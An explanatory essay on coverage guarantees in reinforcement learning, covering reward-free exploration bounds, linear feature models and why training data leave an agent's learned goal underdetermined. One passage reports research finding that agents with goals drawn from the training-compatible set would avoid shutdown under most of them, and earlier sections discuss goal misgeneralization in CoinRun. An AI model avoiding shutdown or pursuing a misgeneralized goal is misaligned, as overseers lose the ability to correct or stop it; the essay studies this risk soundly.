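# Why deep RL and language-model fine-tuning fall far short of coverage guarantees

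## What a coverage guarantee promises and why it bears on goals

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games and control robots, and to fine-tune language models that have already learned to predict text. An agent learns from the situations it meets in training, but most environments contain far more. Part of RL theory therefore deals with *coverage*, which is how widely the data range over the possible situations. A coverage guarantee is a theorem that an agent exploring by a given method for a stated number of episodes will see enough of an environment for some purpose. In the most demanding version, the purpose is to do well under any reward.

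The most widely used RL methods have no coverage guarantee. Deep RL, in which a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and RL fine-tuning of language models both learn mainly from what the network happens to do during training. This leaves gaps in what the agent can do, and it also leaves open which goal the agent has learned to pursue. If two goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward in every situation met in training, the training data support both equally, however much data there are.

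### A coin and a wall

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of S states (the situations in which the agent may have to act), A actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, where H is called the *horizon*. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

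In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts every episode in cell 4, and a coin lies in cell 5, against the right-hand wall. An episode has six steps, and in each the agent moves one cell left or right (a move into a wall leaves it where it is). If the agent steps on a pressure plate in cell 2, the coin slides to cell 1 for the rest of the episode. A state is the agent's cell together with the coin's cell. Eight such combinations can occur, so there are S = 8 states, A = 2 actions and H = 6 steps. The designer wants the agent to reach the coin, and gives it one point for each step it spends in the coin's cell.

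The best policy is to move right every time, which earns five points. This policy is also best for a different goal, being at the right-hand wall, and an agent following it gets the same rewards at the same times under either goal.

A policy's *occupancy* is how often it visits each state at each step. At step 3, the move-right policy is in cell 5 with probability 1, and a policy that always moves left is in cell 2 with probability 1. A policy that picks moves at random is in cell 2 with probability 1/4, cell 4 with probability 1/2 and cell 5 with probability 1/4.

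In cell 2, when the agent has just stepped on the plate and the coin is now in cell 1, the best move depends on the goal. An agent that keeps moving left from here earns three points under the coin goal and none under the wall goal, while one that keeps moving right earns one point under the wall goal and none under the coin goal. A *goal-separating state* is a state like this, in which the best behaviour under one goal is clearly worse under another. An agent that starts out moving at random will enter this state often at first, but hardly ever once it learns to move right.

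Without the plate, the corridor is a simple version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin at the end of a level. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses CoinRun to illustrate the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited in training. Since the coin was at the end of every training level, the set for CoinRun includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. The example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which the agent ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere and went to the end of the level. That paper uses "goal misgeneralization" to describe cases where an agent still acts capably in changed surroundings but appears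 to optimise a different reward.

If two reward functions agree at every state and action in the training data, more data from those states and actions would not have helped tell them apart. The training record would have been the same under either function, so any procedure that works from that record must return the same answer in both cases. If that answer is right, it is for some reason other than the data.

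An agent can distinguish two given goals by visiting one suitable state. In the corridor, stepping into cell 1 after the coin has moved there earns a point if the reward is for coins and nothing if it is for walls. Cell 2 gives no reward under either goal, but the two goals favour different actions there, and the rewards that confirm the difference come one step later. To distinguish every possible pair of goals, the agent must visit every state, because for any unvisited state one can write down two rewards that differ only there. A designer who knows which confusion to worry about therefore needs only a few levels with the coin in an unusual place, but one who doesn't know needs something closer to a coverage guarantee.

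### Exploring without a reward

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the demand for full coverage into a two-phase protocol. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes and records its states and actions but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the environment. It gets a reward function, possibly one chosen to be difficult for the recorded data, and must use its records to compute a policy whose expected reward is close to the best possible. Better exploration methods need fewer episodes for the agent to do this reliably.

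Some states are so hard to reach that no method could gather much data on them, so Jin and colleagues exclude them. They call a state s at step h *δ-significant* if at least one policy reaches it at that step with probability δ or more. In their five-state example, the agent starts in s0, takes one of two actions, and then stays in whichever state it lands in. Neither action leads to s4, and the best chance of landing in s2 is one in a million. If δ is one in a hundred thousand, s2 and s4 are insignificant, while s1 and s3 are significant.

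A state's significance depends on what the environment permits, not on what the agent does. Cell 2 at step 3 has the highest possible significance because the policy of always moving left reaches it every time, even though a well-trained agent never goes there.

The guarantee is that, with a probability as near to 1 as one likes, the exploration method gathers data in which every significant state has a reasonable share. Write P(s, a, h | π) for the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a there, and μ(s, a, h) for the same probability under the distribution that generates the data. Then for every δ-significant s and h, every action a and every policy π:

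P(s, a, h | π) / μ(s, a, h) ≤ 2SAH

In words, no policy visits a significant state and takes a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as the exploring agent did. For the corridor, the factor is 2 × 8 × 2 × 6 = 192. For each of the two moves, some policy is certain to be in cell 2 at step 3 and make that move, so the exploring agent must do the same in at least one episode in 192 on average. Over 19,200 episodes, that gives at least 100 expected trials of each move. An agent that always moves right is never in cell 2 at step 3, so its data include no trials of either move there.

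The method behind the bound trains the agent to reach each state s at each step h separately. The agent receives an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else, and an existing RL algorithm called EULER uses this reward to learn policies that get there. On arrival the agent picks its action at random, so that every action gets tried. After this has been done for all S × H combinations, the agent pools the resulting policies and collects its data by running one from the pool, picked at random, in each episode. The bound contains the factor 2SAH because the pool splits its episodes among SH targets, the random choice on arrival splits them again among A actions, and the learned policies reach their target at least half as often as the best policy would.

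Planning is simpler. The agent counts how often each action led from each state to each next state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and gives the resulting model to any standard planner. Jin and colleagues prove that, with an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of states, the model predicts the total reward of every policy under every reward function to within a chosen margin ε. The planner's policy is then within 3ε of the best. The neglected states add little error because Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and since no single reward exceeds 1, a visit to one of them can change the remaining reward by at most H. The total error from neglected states is therefore at most SH × H × δ, or ε/2.

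Jin and colleagues remark that if the agent also records the true reward as it explores, its visits to the significant states and actions are enough to learn the reward function as well. Any rival goal that assigns a different reward at one of those states conflicts with the record, even if the agent's score would never have exposed the conflict. In the corridor, moving right is the best policy whether the goal is the coin or the wall, so an agent pursuing the wall loses nothing in training and passes every test that begins in cell 4 with the coin in cell 5. The evidence against the wall goal is in cells 1 and 2, off the path that a good agent takes, and only an agent with some reason to leave that path will collect it.

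### Two meanings of coverage

A promise about every policy is strong, and much of the literature uses "coverage" for a weaker condition. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) define both in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. *All-policy coverage*, which they call concentrability, is the largest ratio of a policy's occupancy to the data's, over all policies, steps, states and actions. *Single-policy coverage* is the largest such ratio for one good policy, normally the optimal one. For both, lower is better and the minimum is 1.

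Someone with perfect knowledge of the environment could weight each state and action by the highest probability with which any policy reaches it. The analysis by Xie and colleagues implies that the all-policy ratio then never exceeds SA, which is 16 for the corridor. The method of Jin and colleagues requires no prior knowledge of how the environment responds, and it gets within a factor of 2H of SA on the significant states. A perfect single-policy ratio is easier to achieve, because data from the optimal policy have a ratio of exactly 1 in any environment. Data from an agent that always moves right therefore have perfect single-policy coverage of the corridor, but their all-policy ratio is infinite because they contain no visit to cell 2.

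Single-policy coverage is a sensible requirement when the goal is to perform well. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset, which can range from pure expert data, with a ratio of 1, to data that cover even the states no satisfactory policy visits. Close to the expert end, the learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes twice the data. Further out, it shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data. Narrow expert data are therefore more efficient for anyone who wants competence, which partly explains why practitioners rarely feel the lack of the states that such data leave out.

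In work on language models, "coverage" usually means single-policy coverage. A state in this setting is the prompt plus everything generated or received so far, and RL fine-tuning starts from a *base model*. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines the "response coverage" of a base model by how often it generates optimal responses. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) measures a model against one comparison policy that suits the task, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses the word for the base model's probability of producing the desired behaviour. A model with good coverage in this sense produces good answers often enough for training to find and reinforce them. This does not imply that the training data contain the states in which two goals would lead to different behaviour.

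### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose the builders remove the pressure plate. The coin now stays in cell 5 in every episode, and the goal-separating state has gone from significant to impossible because no policy can move the coin. An agent could explore this corridor forever, satisfy the 2SAH bound, and still have no data on whether the goal is the coin or the wall. If the users then place the coin in cell 1, every episode begins in a state that had probability zero in training. All-policy coverage compares policies within one fixed environment, which is not enough in cases like CoinRun with its coin always at the end of the level. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about rewards that a program learns in one environment and uses in another. Where the reachable states differ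 greatly, no guarantee is possible, and the outcome depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

Even when the data are sufficient, what goal a neural network learns, if any, depends on its inductive bias. In Jin and colleagues' protocol, the planner receives a reward function and optimises it as written. Training a neural network instead adjusts its weights until its behaviour scores well, and the network may come to represent the coin, the wall, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

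Krakovna and Kramar had to assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Rewards at unvisited states do not affect the training record, so shuffling them always gives another goal in the set. They then put the agent in a new situation from which it cannot reach any state seen in training. One action there shuts it down, and the others give access to n states that it can revisit repeatedly. If the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, it avoids shutdown under n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or half of them for n = 1 and nine in ten for n = 9. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states the equal-likelihood assumption as a separate premise and points out that adding more such states makes shutdown-favouring goals arbitrarily improbable.

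The result is a useful measure of how much the training data can leave open. It is a much weaker forecast, because the share changes with the number of states in the model and depends more on that number than on anything known about training. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifications they would like to see relaxed.

A further difficulty arises when researchers try to infer a trained agent's goal from its behaviour without seeing its rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. More observation of the same behaviour does not remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable for several kinds of evidence. One family comes from potential shaping, in which we choose any number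 Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Along any path the additions cancel except at the start, so the same behaviour stays optimal, and someone who knew the optimal choices in every state could not tell the new reward from the old. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many unknowns remain when the agent also values some randomness in its choices. With n states and k actions the reward has nk unknowns, and the policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, leaving n open. Potential shaping is harmless because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. A more serious ambiguity arises when a reward depends on the state an action leads to, because two rewards can then agree on average under the training environment's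 transition probabilities and differ by any amount once those probabilities change. Cao and colleagues show that the reward becomes identifiable, up to a constant, if we can also observe the agent pursuing it under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment.

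## How the cost of full coverage grows with the number of states

Jin and colleagues guarantee that an exploring agent will give every significant state a reasonable share of its visits. The number of episodes this takes rises steeply with the number of states. The example used here is an environment with S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and a horizon of H = 10 steps. The agent explores without a reward, and must then come within ε = 0.1 of the best expected total for any reward function it is given, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The formulas and figures below leave out constant factors and logarithms, as researchers usually do when comparing such bounds.

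### The price of each stage

Jin and colleagues' method first learns to reach each state at each step, which makes SH = 1,000 separate targets in the example. The algorithm EULER spends about S²AH⁴/δ episodes on each target, where δ = ε/(2SH²) is the threshold of significance, one in 200,000 in the example. The first stage takes so many episodes because even the best policy for reaching a barely significant state succeeds only once in 200,000 episodes, and EULER has to find policies that succeed at least half as often. Over all SH targets, the first stage takes about H⁷S⁴A/ε episodes.

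In the second stage, the agent runs the pooled policies for about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes and records the transitions. Planning from these transitions takes computation but no further episodes.

Summaries of the result usually give only the second amount, because it grows faster as ε shrinks. In the example, it is 4 × 10¹¹ episodes, but the "lower-order" first stage needs 4 × 10¹⁶, which is 100,000 times more. The first stage needs fewer episodes than the second only when ε is below 1/(SH)², which is one in a million here.

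Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, did away with separate targets by adapting an algorithm that Fiechter published in 1994. Their agent keeps one number for each state, action and step: an upper limit on how wrong its predictions of future reward could be from there, under any policy and any reward. Apart from a cap on its size, the limit is

E(s, a, h) = (H − h) √(2β/n) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) max E(s′, b, h + 1)

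Here n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s at step h, p̂ is its current estimate of the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum is over next actions b. The first term measures uncertainty about this action, and the second adds uncertainty about later steps. The agent always takes the action with the largest limit, so it moves toward the parts of the environment where its estimates are most uncertain. It stops when the limit at the start of the episode falls to ε/2. Because β grows roughly in proportion to S, the agent needs about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes in total.

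*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) then replaced the usual exploration bonus, which shrinks as 1/√n, with one that shrinks as 1/n. This change and a sharper analysis lowered the upper bound on sample complexity to H³S²A/ε². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in general.

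| Source | Episodes needed for any reward | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Ménard and colleagues | H³S²A/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Ridel and Cohen (lower bound) | H³S²A/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |

These bounds allow the transition probabilities to change from one step to the next. If they stay the same, as the rules of most games do, the bounds shrink by a factor of H. Ridel and Cohen translate the result of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) into H²S²A/ε² for this case, and Jin and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of the same size. The example then requires 4 × 10⁸ episodes. In both cases, the bounds grow with S², so doubling the number of states quadruples the number of episodes.

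Four billion episodes of ten steps make 4 × 10¹⁰ steps. The standard budget for training a deep RL agent on an Atari video game is 200 million frames, so full coverage of a 100-state environment would take 200 times as many steps as that budget has frames. The provable number of steps is far higher once the constants omitted from the formulas are included. Ridel and Cohen's upper bound of this form has a constant of more than a billion, though the constant was mostly chosen to make the proof convenient and is a poor guide to how many episodes their algorithm would need in practice.

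### Spreading visits evenly

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues proposed a seemingly simpler method, maximum-entropy exploration, and proved it efficient. Instead of using targets and error limits, it looks for one policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible. Jin and colleagues work out what it would take to get a coverage guarantee like theirs from this method. In their account, it maximises the log-probability of visiting a state, averaged over all S states. A policy that maximised this average exactly would have about the coverage they want, but the method only comes within some error of the maximum.

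An average over S states can look good while one state goes almost unvisited, since that state contributes only 1/S of the total. Ruling this out requires an error of about 1/S. The number of episodes the method uses grows with S² divided by the cube of the error, so with an error of 1/S it grows with S² × S³ = S⁵. Doubling the number of states then multiplies the number of episodes by 32. Jin and colleagues show only that this many episodes are enough, and acknowledge that a sharper analysis might lower the number.

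The difficulty seems to come more from the optimisation than from the idea of spreading visits. Ridel and Cohen start from nearly the same objective, a sum of logarithms over states, actions and steps. They approximate it in a single run with an artificial reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a state and action, and get a good exploring policy after about H⁴S²A/ε episodes. The agent must still use that policy to collect enough data for planning, and the lower bound applies to any exploration method.

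### Why the number of states enters squared

At each step, a model of the environment contains a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, or about S²A numbers. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) points out that a reward function contains only SA. This difference in size cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent that knows its reward in advance faces the same S²A unknown probabilities yet needs S times less data than full coverage does. The amounts of data differ because different errors can do harm in each case.

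Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. The frequency it has recorded for each next state is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that, before the agent's first try, the designer chose 50 of the states to give a reward of 1. Some of the 50 recorded frequencies are too high and others too low, so the errors mostly cancel, and the predicted chance of a reward is off by about 0.4 percentage points on average.

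Someone who chooses the reward after seeing the data can set it to 1 in exactly those states whose frequencies came out too high. The errors then add up instead of canceling, and the model predicts a 54% chance of a reward when the true chance is about 50%. If another action earns a certain 0.52, the planner will wrongly reject it. The error is ten times larger than before, a factor equal to the square root of the number of states. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, the agent needs 100 times as many trials to get back to the earlier accuracy, and this 100 is the second factor of S.

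The lower bounds come from environments built to make such errors unavoidable. Jin and colleagues' building block is a state from which every action leads at random to one of 2n final states. Each final state's probability is within a fraction ε of 1/(2n), but the agent does not know which probabilities are above that value and which are below. A single trial gives on the order of ε² bits of information about these deviations. An agent that could plan well for every possible reward on the final states would in effect know on the order of n bits about each of the A actions. Learning one block therefore takes about nA/ε² trials.

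Jin and colleagues then put n of these blocks at the bottom of a binary tree, all sharing the same 2n final states. The agent knows the tree and can steer to any block. A reward of 1 at the entrance to one block means that a good policy must go there, and since that could turn out to be any block, the agent has to learn all n. This takes n × nA/ε² trials. The environment has at most 4n states, so the total is proportional to S²A/ε². One factor of S comes from the number of states whose transitions the agent has to learn, and the other from the number of states those transitions can lead to.

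Longer episodes also require more trials. An agent that lands in a final state stays there and collects its reward at every remaining step, so a wrong choice at the block loses about H times as much reward. The agent must therefore know the probabilities H times more accurately, which takes H² times as many trials. Ridel and Cohen added a third factor of H by letting the agent wait at the top of the tree and making the probabilities in each block different at each step. Under a suitable reward, the agent does well only if it leaves the top at one particular step, and it does not learn which step until it has finished exploring. It must therefore learn the probabilities for roughly nH blocks instead of n. Ménard and colleagues had expected an extra factor of H when transitions change with the step, and this factor appeared as a conjecture in later work.

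### What a list of possible goals would save

In the 100-state example, the person choosing the reward could choose any of 2¹⁰⁰ sets of states to reward. If the designers instead list the candidate rewards before the agent explores, errors in the data can match a listed reward only by chance. The chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of trials, so guarding against large errors on all N rewards takes only about log N times as much data as guarding against them on one. The factor of S returns when the list contains every set of states, because the logarithm of 2ˢ is proportional to S.

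Zhang and colleagues proved this for their UCBZERO algorithm. It needs about H⁵SA log N/ε² episodes for a list of N rewards, and they show that the logarithm is unavoidable in their setting, where the agent sees only noisy samples of each reward. Going from a thousand rewards to a million therefore at most doubles the bound. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of episodes to H³SA/ε² for lists whose length is at most polynomial in S, A and H. Even a single reward known in advance requires this many. In the example, this is 4 × 10⁷ episodes, a hundredth of the number needed when the reward can be anything.

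Current algorithms save the full factor of S only when the policies must be very accurate. Li and colleagues' bound has a second term, H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which limits the full saving to ε below about 1/(HSA)³, or one in 64 billion in the example. Ridel and Cohen reduced this term to H⁴S²A/ε, so the saving begins once ε falls below about 1/H, or 0.1, and is complete below about 1/(SH), or one in a thousand. At ε = 0.1, their second term alone comes to 4 × 10⁹ episodes, as many as full reward-free exploration requires.

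A designer worried about a few specific goals, such as the coin and the wall, could thus in principle get a guarantee with much less data than one who wants to allow for every goal. But the designer has to list those goals without looking at the data the agent recorded, because the argument about chance doesn't apply to a goal added afterwards.

A list also reduces visits less than one might expect. UCBZERO explores without using the rewards. Zhang and colleagues show that in K episodes it tries each action in each state, at each step, a number of times at least proportional to Kρ²/(H²SA), where ρ is the highest probability with which any policy reaches that state at that step. For a state that some policy always reaches, this is one trial in every 40,000 episodes of the example. The agent still visits every state it can reach, but with a list it can use rougher estimates of the transition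 probabilities there. The visits may be what matters for telling goals apart, because an agent that records its true reward without noise learns the reward for a state and action from a single trial, without accurate estimates of all S²A transition probabilities.

An agent visits states much less evenly when a known reward steers its exploration. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated a chain of 31 states in which the agent starts in the middle, moves left or right with a 10% chance of slipping the other way, and earns a reward of 1 at the right-hand end. An agent that moved at random never reached either end. Their reward-free algorithm explored the whole chain. A second algorithm, which observed the reward while exploring, concentrated on the right-hand side and needed far fewer samples to find a good policy. Its data would be of little use for deciding later whether the agent should also value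 the left-hand end.

Zhang and colleagues' theory does not predict this advantage. For a single task, UCBZERO has the same worst-case guarantee as the algorithm they adapted it from, which does receive the reward, and they conclude that exploiting the reward does not necessarily speed up learning. Two algorithms with the same worst-case bound can still behave very differently in an ordinary environment.

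### When the environment is easier than the worst case

The lower bound shows only that some environments with S states require this much exploration. In those environments, every action at the bottom of the tree scatters the agent almost evenly over half the states, and a practitioner may object that few environments behave this way. If each action can lead to at most k different states, and the agent knows which ones, the model has only kSA unknown probabilities, so k would probably replace the second factor of S.

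In the extreme case, k is 1 and every action has a certain outcome. If the rules also stay the same from step to step, trying each action once in each state is enough to learn the environment completely. While any action reachable within an episode remains untried, the route to it contains a first untried action, which the agent already knows how to reach. The agent can therefore try a new pair of state and action in every episode, so it needs at most as many episodes as there are reachable pairs. For S = 100 and A = 4, that is at most 400 episodes, compared with several hundred million or more in the worst case.

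The corridor with the pressure plate is an environment of this kind, and five well-chosen episodes can try all 16 state-action pairs. One episode can try five of the six moves available before the coin has moved. In the other four episodes, the agent goes straight to the plate, trying the sixth move when it steps on, and uses the remaining four moves in each to explore the cells with the coin in its new place. For the same corridor, the general bound H³S²A/ε² gives about 2.8 million episodes at ε = 0.1.

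Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*, study the related problem of finding a good policy for one reward when transitions are deterministic. They give upper and lower bounds that depend on the environment and match up to a factor of H² and logarithms. Their analysis uses minimum flows from graph theory, which find the smallest number of routes through a network that together use each link as often as required. The five episodes in the corridor solve a small minimum-flow problem.

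So the objection is right about the second factor of S, and often about the powers of H and 1/ε as well. But the first factor of S remains, and in games and text it is the larger obstacle. Adding a light switch to the corridor doubles the number of states, because each earlier state can now occur with the light on or off. Ten switches multiply the number of states by 1,024, so covering them all once takes at least 1,024 times as many trials, and the worst-case bound grows by a factor of at least a million. Doors, enemies and collectable objects in a video game have the same effect. A longer episode gives the agent time to change more of them, so the number of reachable states can grow exponentially with the horizon.

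In text, the number of states grows exponentially with length. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its state is everything written so far. Different texts are different states and never merge later, so the states form a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of ten tokens. Each episode produces only one response, so an agent would need at least that many episodes to try them all.

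When the model only writes a response, each new token is added to the end of the text, so the transitions are known without collecting any data. Jin and colleagues' protocol would then require no exploration, because the planner is given the reward function and already has a perfect model of the environment. In training, however, the reward is unknown, and without some assumption about how the rewards of different responses are related, the agent's data do not determine the reward of a response it has never tried.

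## Replacing states with features, and what stays uncovered

An agent that can write 10⁴⁷ different responses will try only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to predict the results of the rest from the ones it has tried. Theorists make this possible by describing each state-action pair with a list of d numbers, its *features*, and assuming that rewards and transitions depend on the features in a simple way. They usually assume linearity, which means the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with the same unknown weights in every state.

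In the corridor, two features can express both goals. The first is 1 when the agent is at the right-hand wall and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 when the agent is in the coin's cell and 0 elsewhere. The wall goal has weights of 1 and 0 on these features, and the coin goal has weights of 0 and 1. An agent that records its reward in cell 5 with the coin there, and again in cell 1 after the coin has moved, can work out both weights and therefore the reward in all eight states, including those it has never visited.

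An agent that always moves right sees only the features (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its rewards fix the sum of the two weights but not how the sum divides between them. A standard measure of how uncertain a prediction is for features φ is

φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ = I + Σ φₖφₖᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over all the features φₖ in the agent's data. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the measure is 1/(n + 1) after n visits to the pair, so it generalises visit counts. After 1,000 visits to the coin at the wall, the measure for (1, 1) has fallen from 2 to 0.001. For (0, 1), a coin away from the wall, it has fallen only from 1 to 0.5, and more such visits cannot take it below that. A hundred visits to a coin away from the wall would bring it down to about 0.01. Coverage now means having enough data in every direction of feature space that some policy can reach.

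### Two linear models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied exploration without a reward in the *linear MDP* (MDP is short for Markov decision process), where transitions are linear as well:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′) and r(s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) θᵢ

The sums run over the d features. The agent is given φ but not μ or θ. If V(s′) is the value of the next state s′, the expected value of V(s′) is Σ φᵢ(s, a) wᵢ. Each weight wᵢ is the sum of μᵢ(s′)V(s′) over all next states, so it doesn't depend on the current state. Expected future reward is therefore also a weighted sum of the features. At each step, the planner uses least squares to estimate only d weights, however many states there are.

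Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, used the *linear mixture MDP* instead:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ θᵢ φᵢ(s′ | s, a)

Here the features describe a possible transition. An engineer might have d simulators of a robot, each with different friction, and assume that the real robot behaves like some blend of them. The agent has access to the simulators and has to find the blending weights θ. The reward need not be linear, because the planner receives the whole reward function.

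With a linear mixture, an agent that can do well under any reward no longer necessarily has the data to distinguish every pair of goals. If the mixture is the same everywhere, the agent can learn it in one room and then predict transitions in rooms it has never entered. It can plan well for any reward function it is given, but it has no evidence about the true rewards in those rooms. Text generation is an extreme case, since the agent knows all the transitions from the start.

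In both models, the agent explores by giving itself an artificial reward for uncertainty. Wang and colleagues make this reward proportional to the square root of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ and recompute it in every episode, so the agent seeks out the directions where it has the least data. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also accounts for how hard each direction is to reach. It sorts the directions into groups and doubles the permitted error each time the best chance of reaching a group halves, because errors in rarely reached directions, like those in insignificant states, do little harm.

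### What d features cost

Several open-weight language models with seven or eight billion parameters represent each token by 4,096 numbers. If these served as the features, d² alone would be about 1.7 × 10⁷. The table gives the bounds for d = 4,096, again with H = 10 and ε = 0.1 and without constants or logarithms. It includes a later result from *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang, Zhang and Gu, 2023).

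| Source | Model | Largest reward | Episodes needed | With d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linear MDP | 1 per step | d³H⁶/ε² | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Linear MDP | 1 per step | d²H⁵/ε² + d^(9/2)H⁶/ε | 2 × 10²³ |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues (lower bound) | Linear MDP | 1 per step | d²H²/ε² | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Zhang, Zhou and Gu | Linear mixture | 1 per step | H⁴d(H + d)/ε² | 2 × 10¹³ |
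| Zhang, Zhang and Gu | Linear mixture | H in total | H²d²/ε² | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Zhang, Zhang and Gu | Linear mixture | 1 in total | d²/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |

The reward scale matters when comparing these numbers. An error of 0.1 is a tenth of the maximum if an episode can earn at most 1 in total, but a hundredth if it can earn 10. This difference accounts for the factor of H² between the last two rows. Zhang, Zhang and Gu call their result horizon-free because, with the total capped at 1, it depends on the episode's length only through logarithms. They also prove matching lower bounds. Both results for linear mixtures assume that the transition probabilities stay the same from step to step.

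Wagenmaker and colleagues reduced d³ to d² for linear MDPs, but only in the term that dominates when ε is very small. In the example, their bound's second term is a billion times larger than the d² term, and the older bound of Wang and colleagues is lower. The d² term is the larger one only when ε is below about one in ten billion.

The lower bound of d²H²/ε² holds even if the agent knows its reward function in advance. The proof centers on a one-step problem in which the agent must find an action that points in nearly the same direction as a hidden vector with d coordinates. Each coordinate changes the chance of a reward by only about ε/√d, so learning its sign takes about d/ε² trials, and there are d signs to learn. Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that in linear MDPs, apart from powers of H, preparing for every linear reward is no harder than preparing for one. By contrast, when every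 state had a separate entry, knowing the reward in advance saved a factor of S.

Features reduce the requirement only when d is below about S√A. If an environment has a separate feature for every state-action pair, then d = SA, and d² is A times the S²A in the bound that Ridel and Cohen proved unavoidable. For text, S is so large that almost any usable d is below the threshold.

Later work has mostly improved other aspects of the problem. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a method that needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes and collects them in only H batches, which helps when the exploration policy is hard to change. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the guarantees to nonlinear functions through kernels, which measure similarity between two state-action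 pairs.

### When only the best values are linear

The linear MDP assumption constrains every transition in the environment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that suitable features might be hard to construct in practice. They therefore also examined a weaker assumption, that only the *optimal value function* (the best achievable future reward for each state and action) is linear. They found that the number of samples needed to explore without a reward can then grow as 2ᴴ.

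The proof uses a binary tree with H levels. The agent goes left or right at each level and knows where every branch leads until just before the end. There, only one of 2ᴴ⁻² combinations of state and action leads to a special state, and only one of the two actions in that state leads to the prize. The features of different branches are almost perpendicular, so the outcome of one branch gives the agent almost no information about another. An agent that runs 2ᴴ/100 episodes has at most a 4% chance of finding the special state. Otherwise it has to guess which of the two actions is right, because the reward function it receives afterwards doesn't indicate this. With a horizon of H = 50, 2ᴴ is about 10¹⁵.

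Deterministic environments like this are much easier for an agent that sees the reward as it explores, or for a reward-free agent with a simulator it can start in any state, because a polynomial number of samples is then enough. Designers who can start training episodes in states they choose therefore have a large advantage over an agent that must reach those states on its own.

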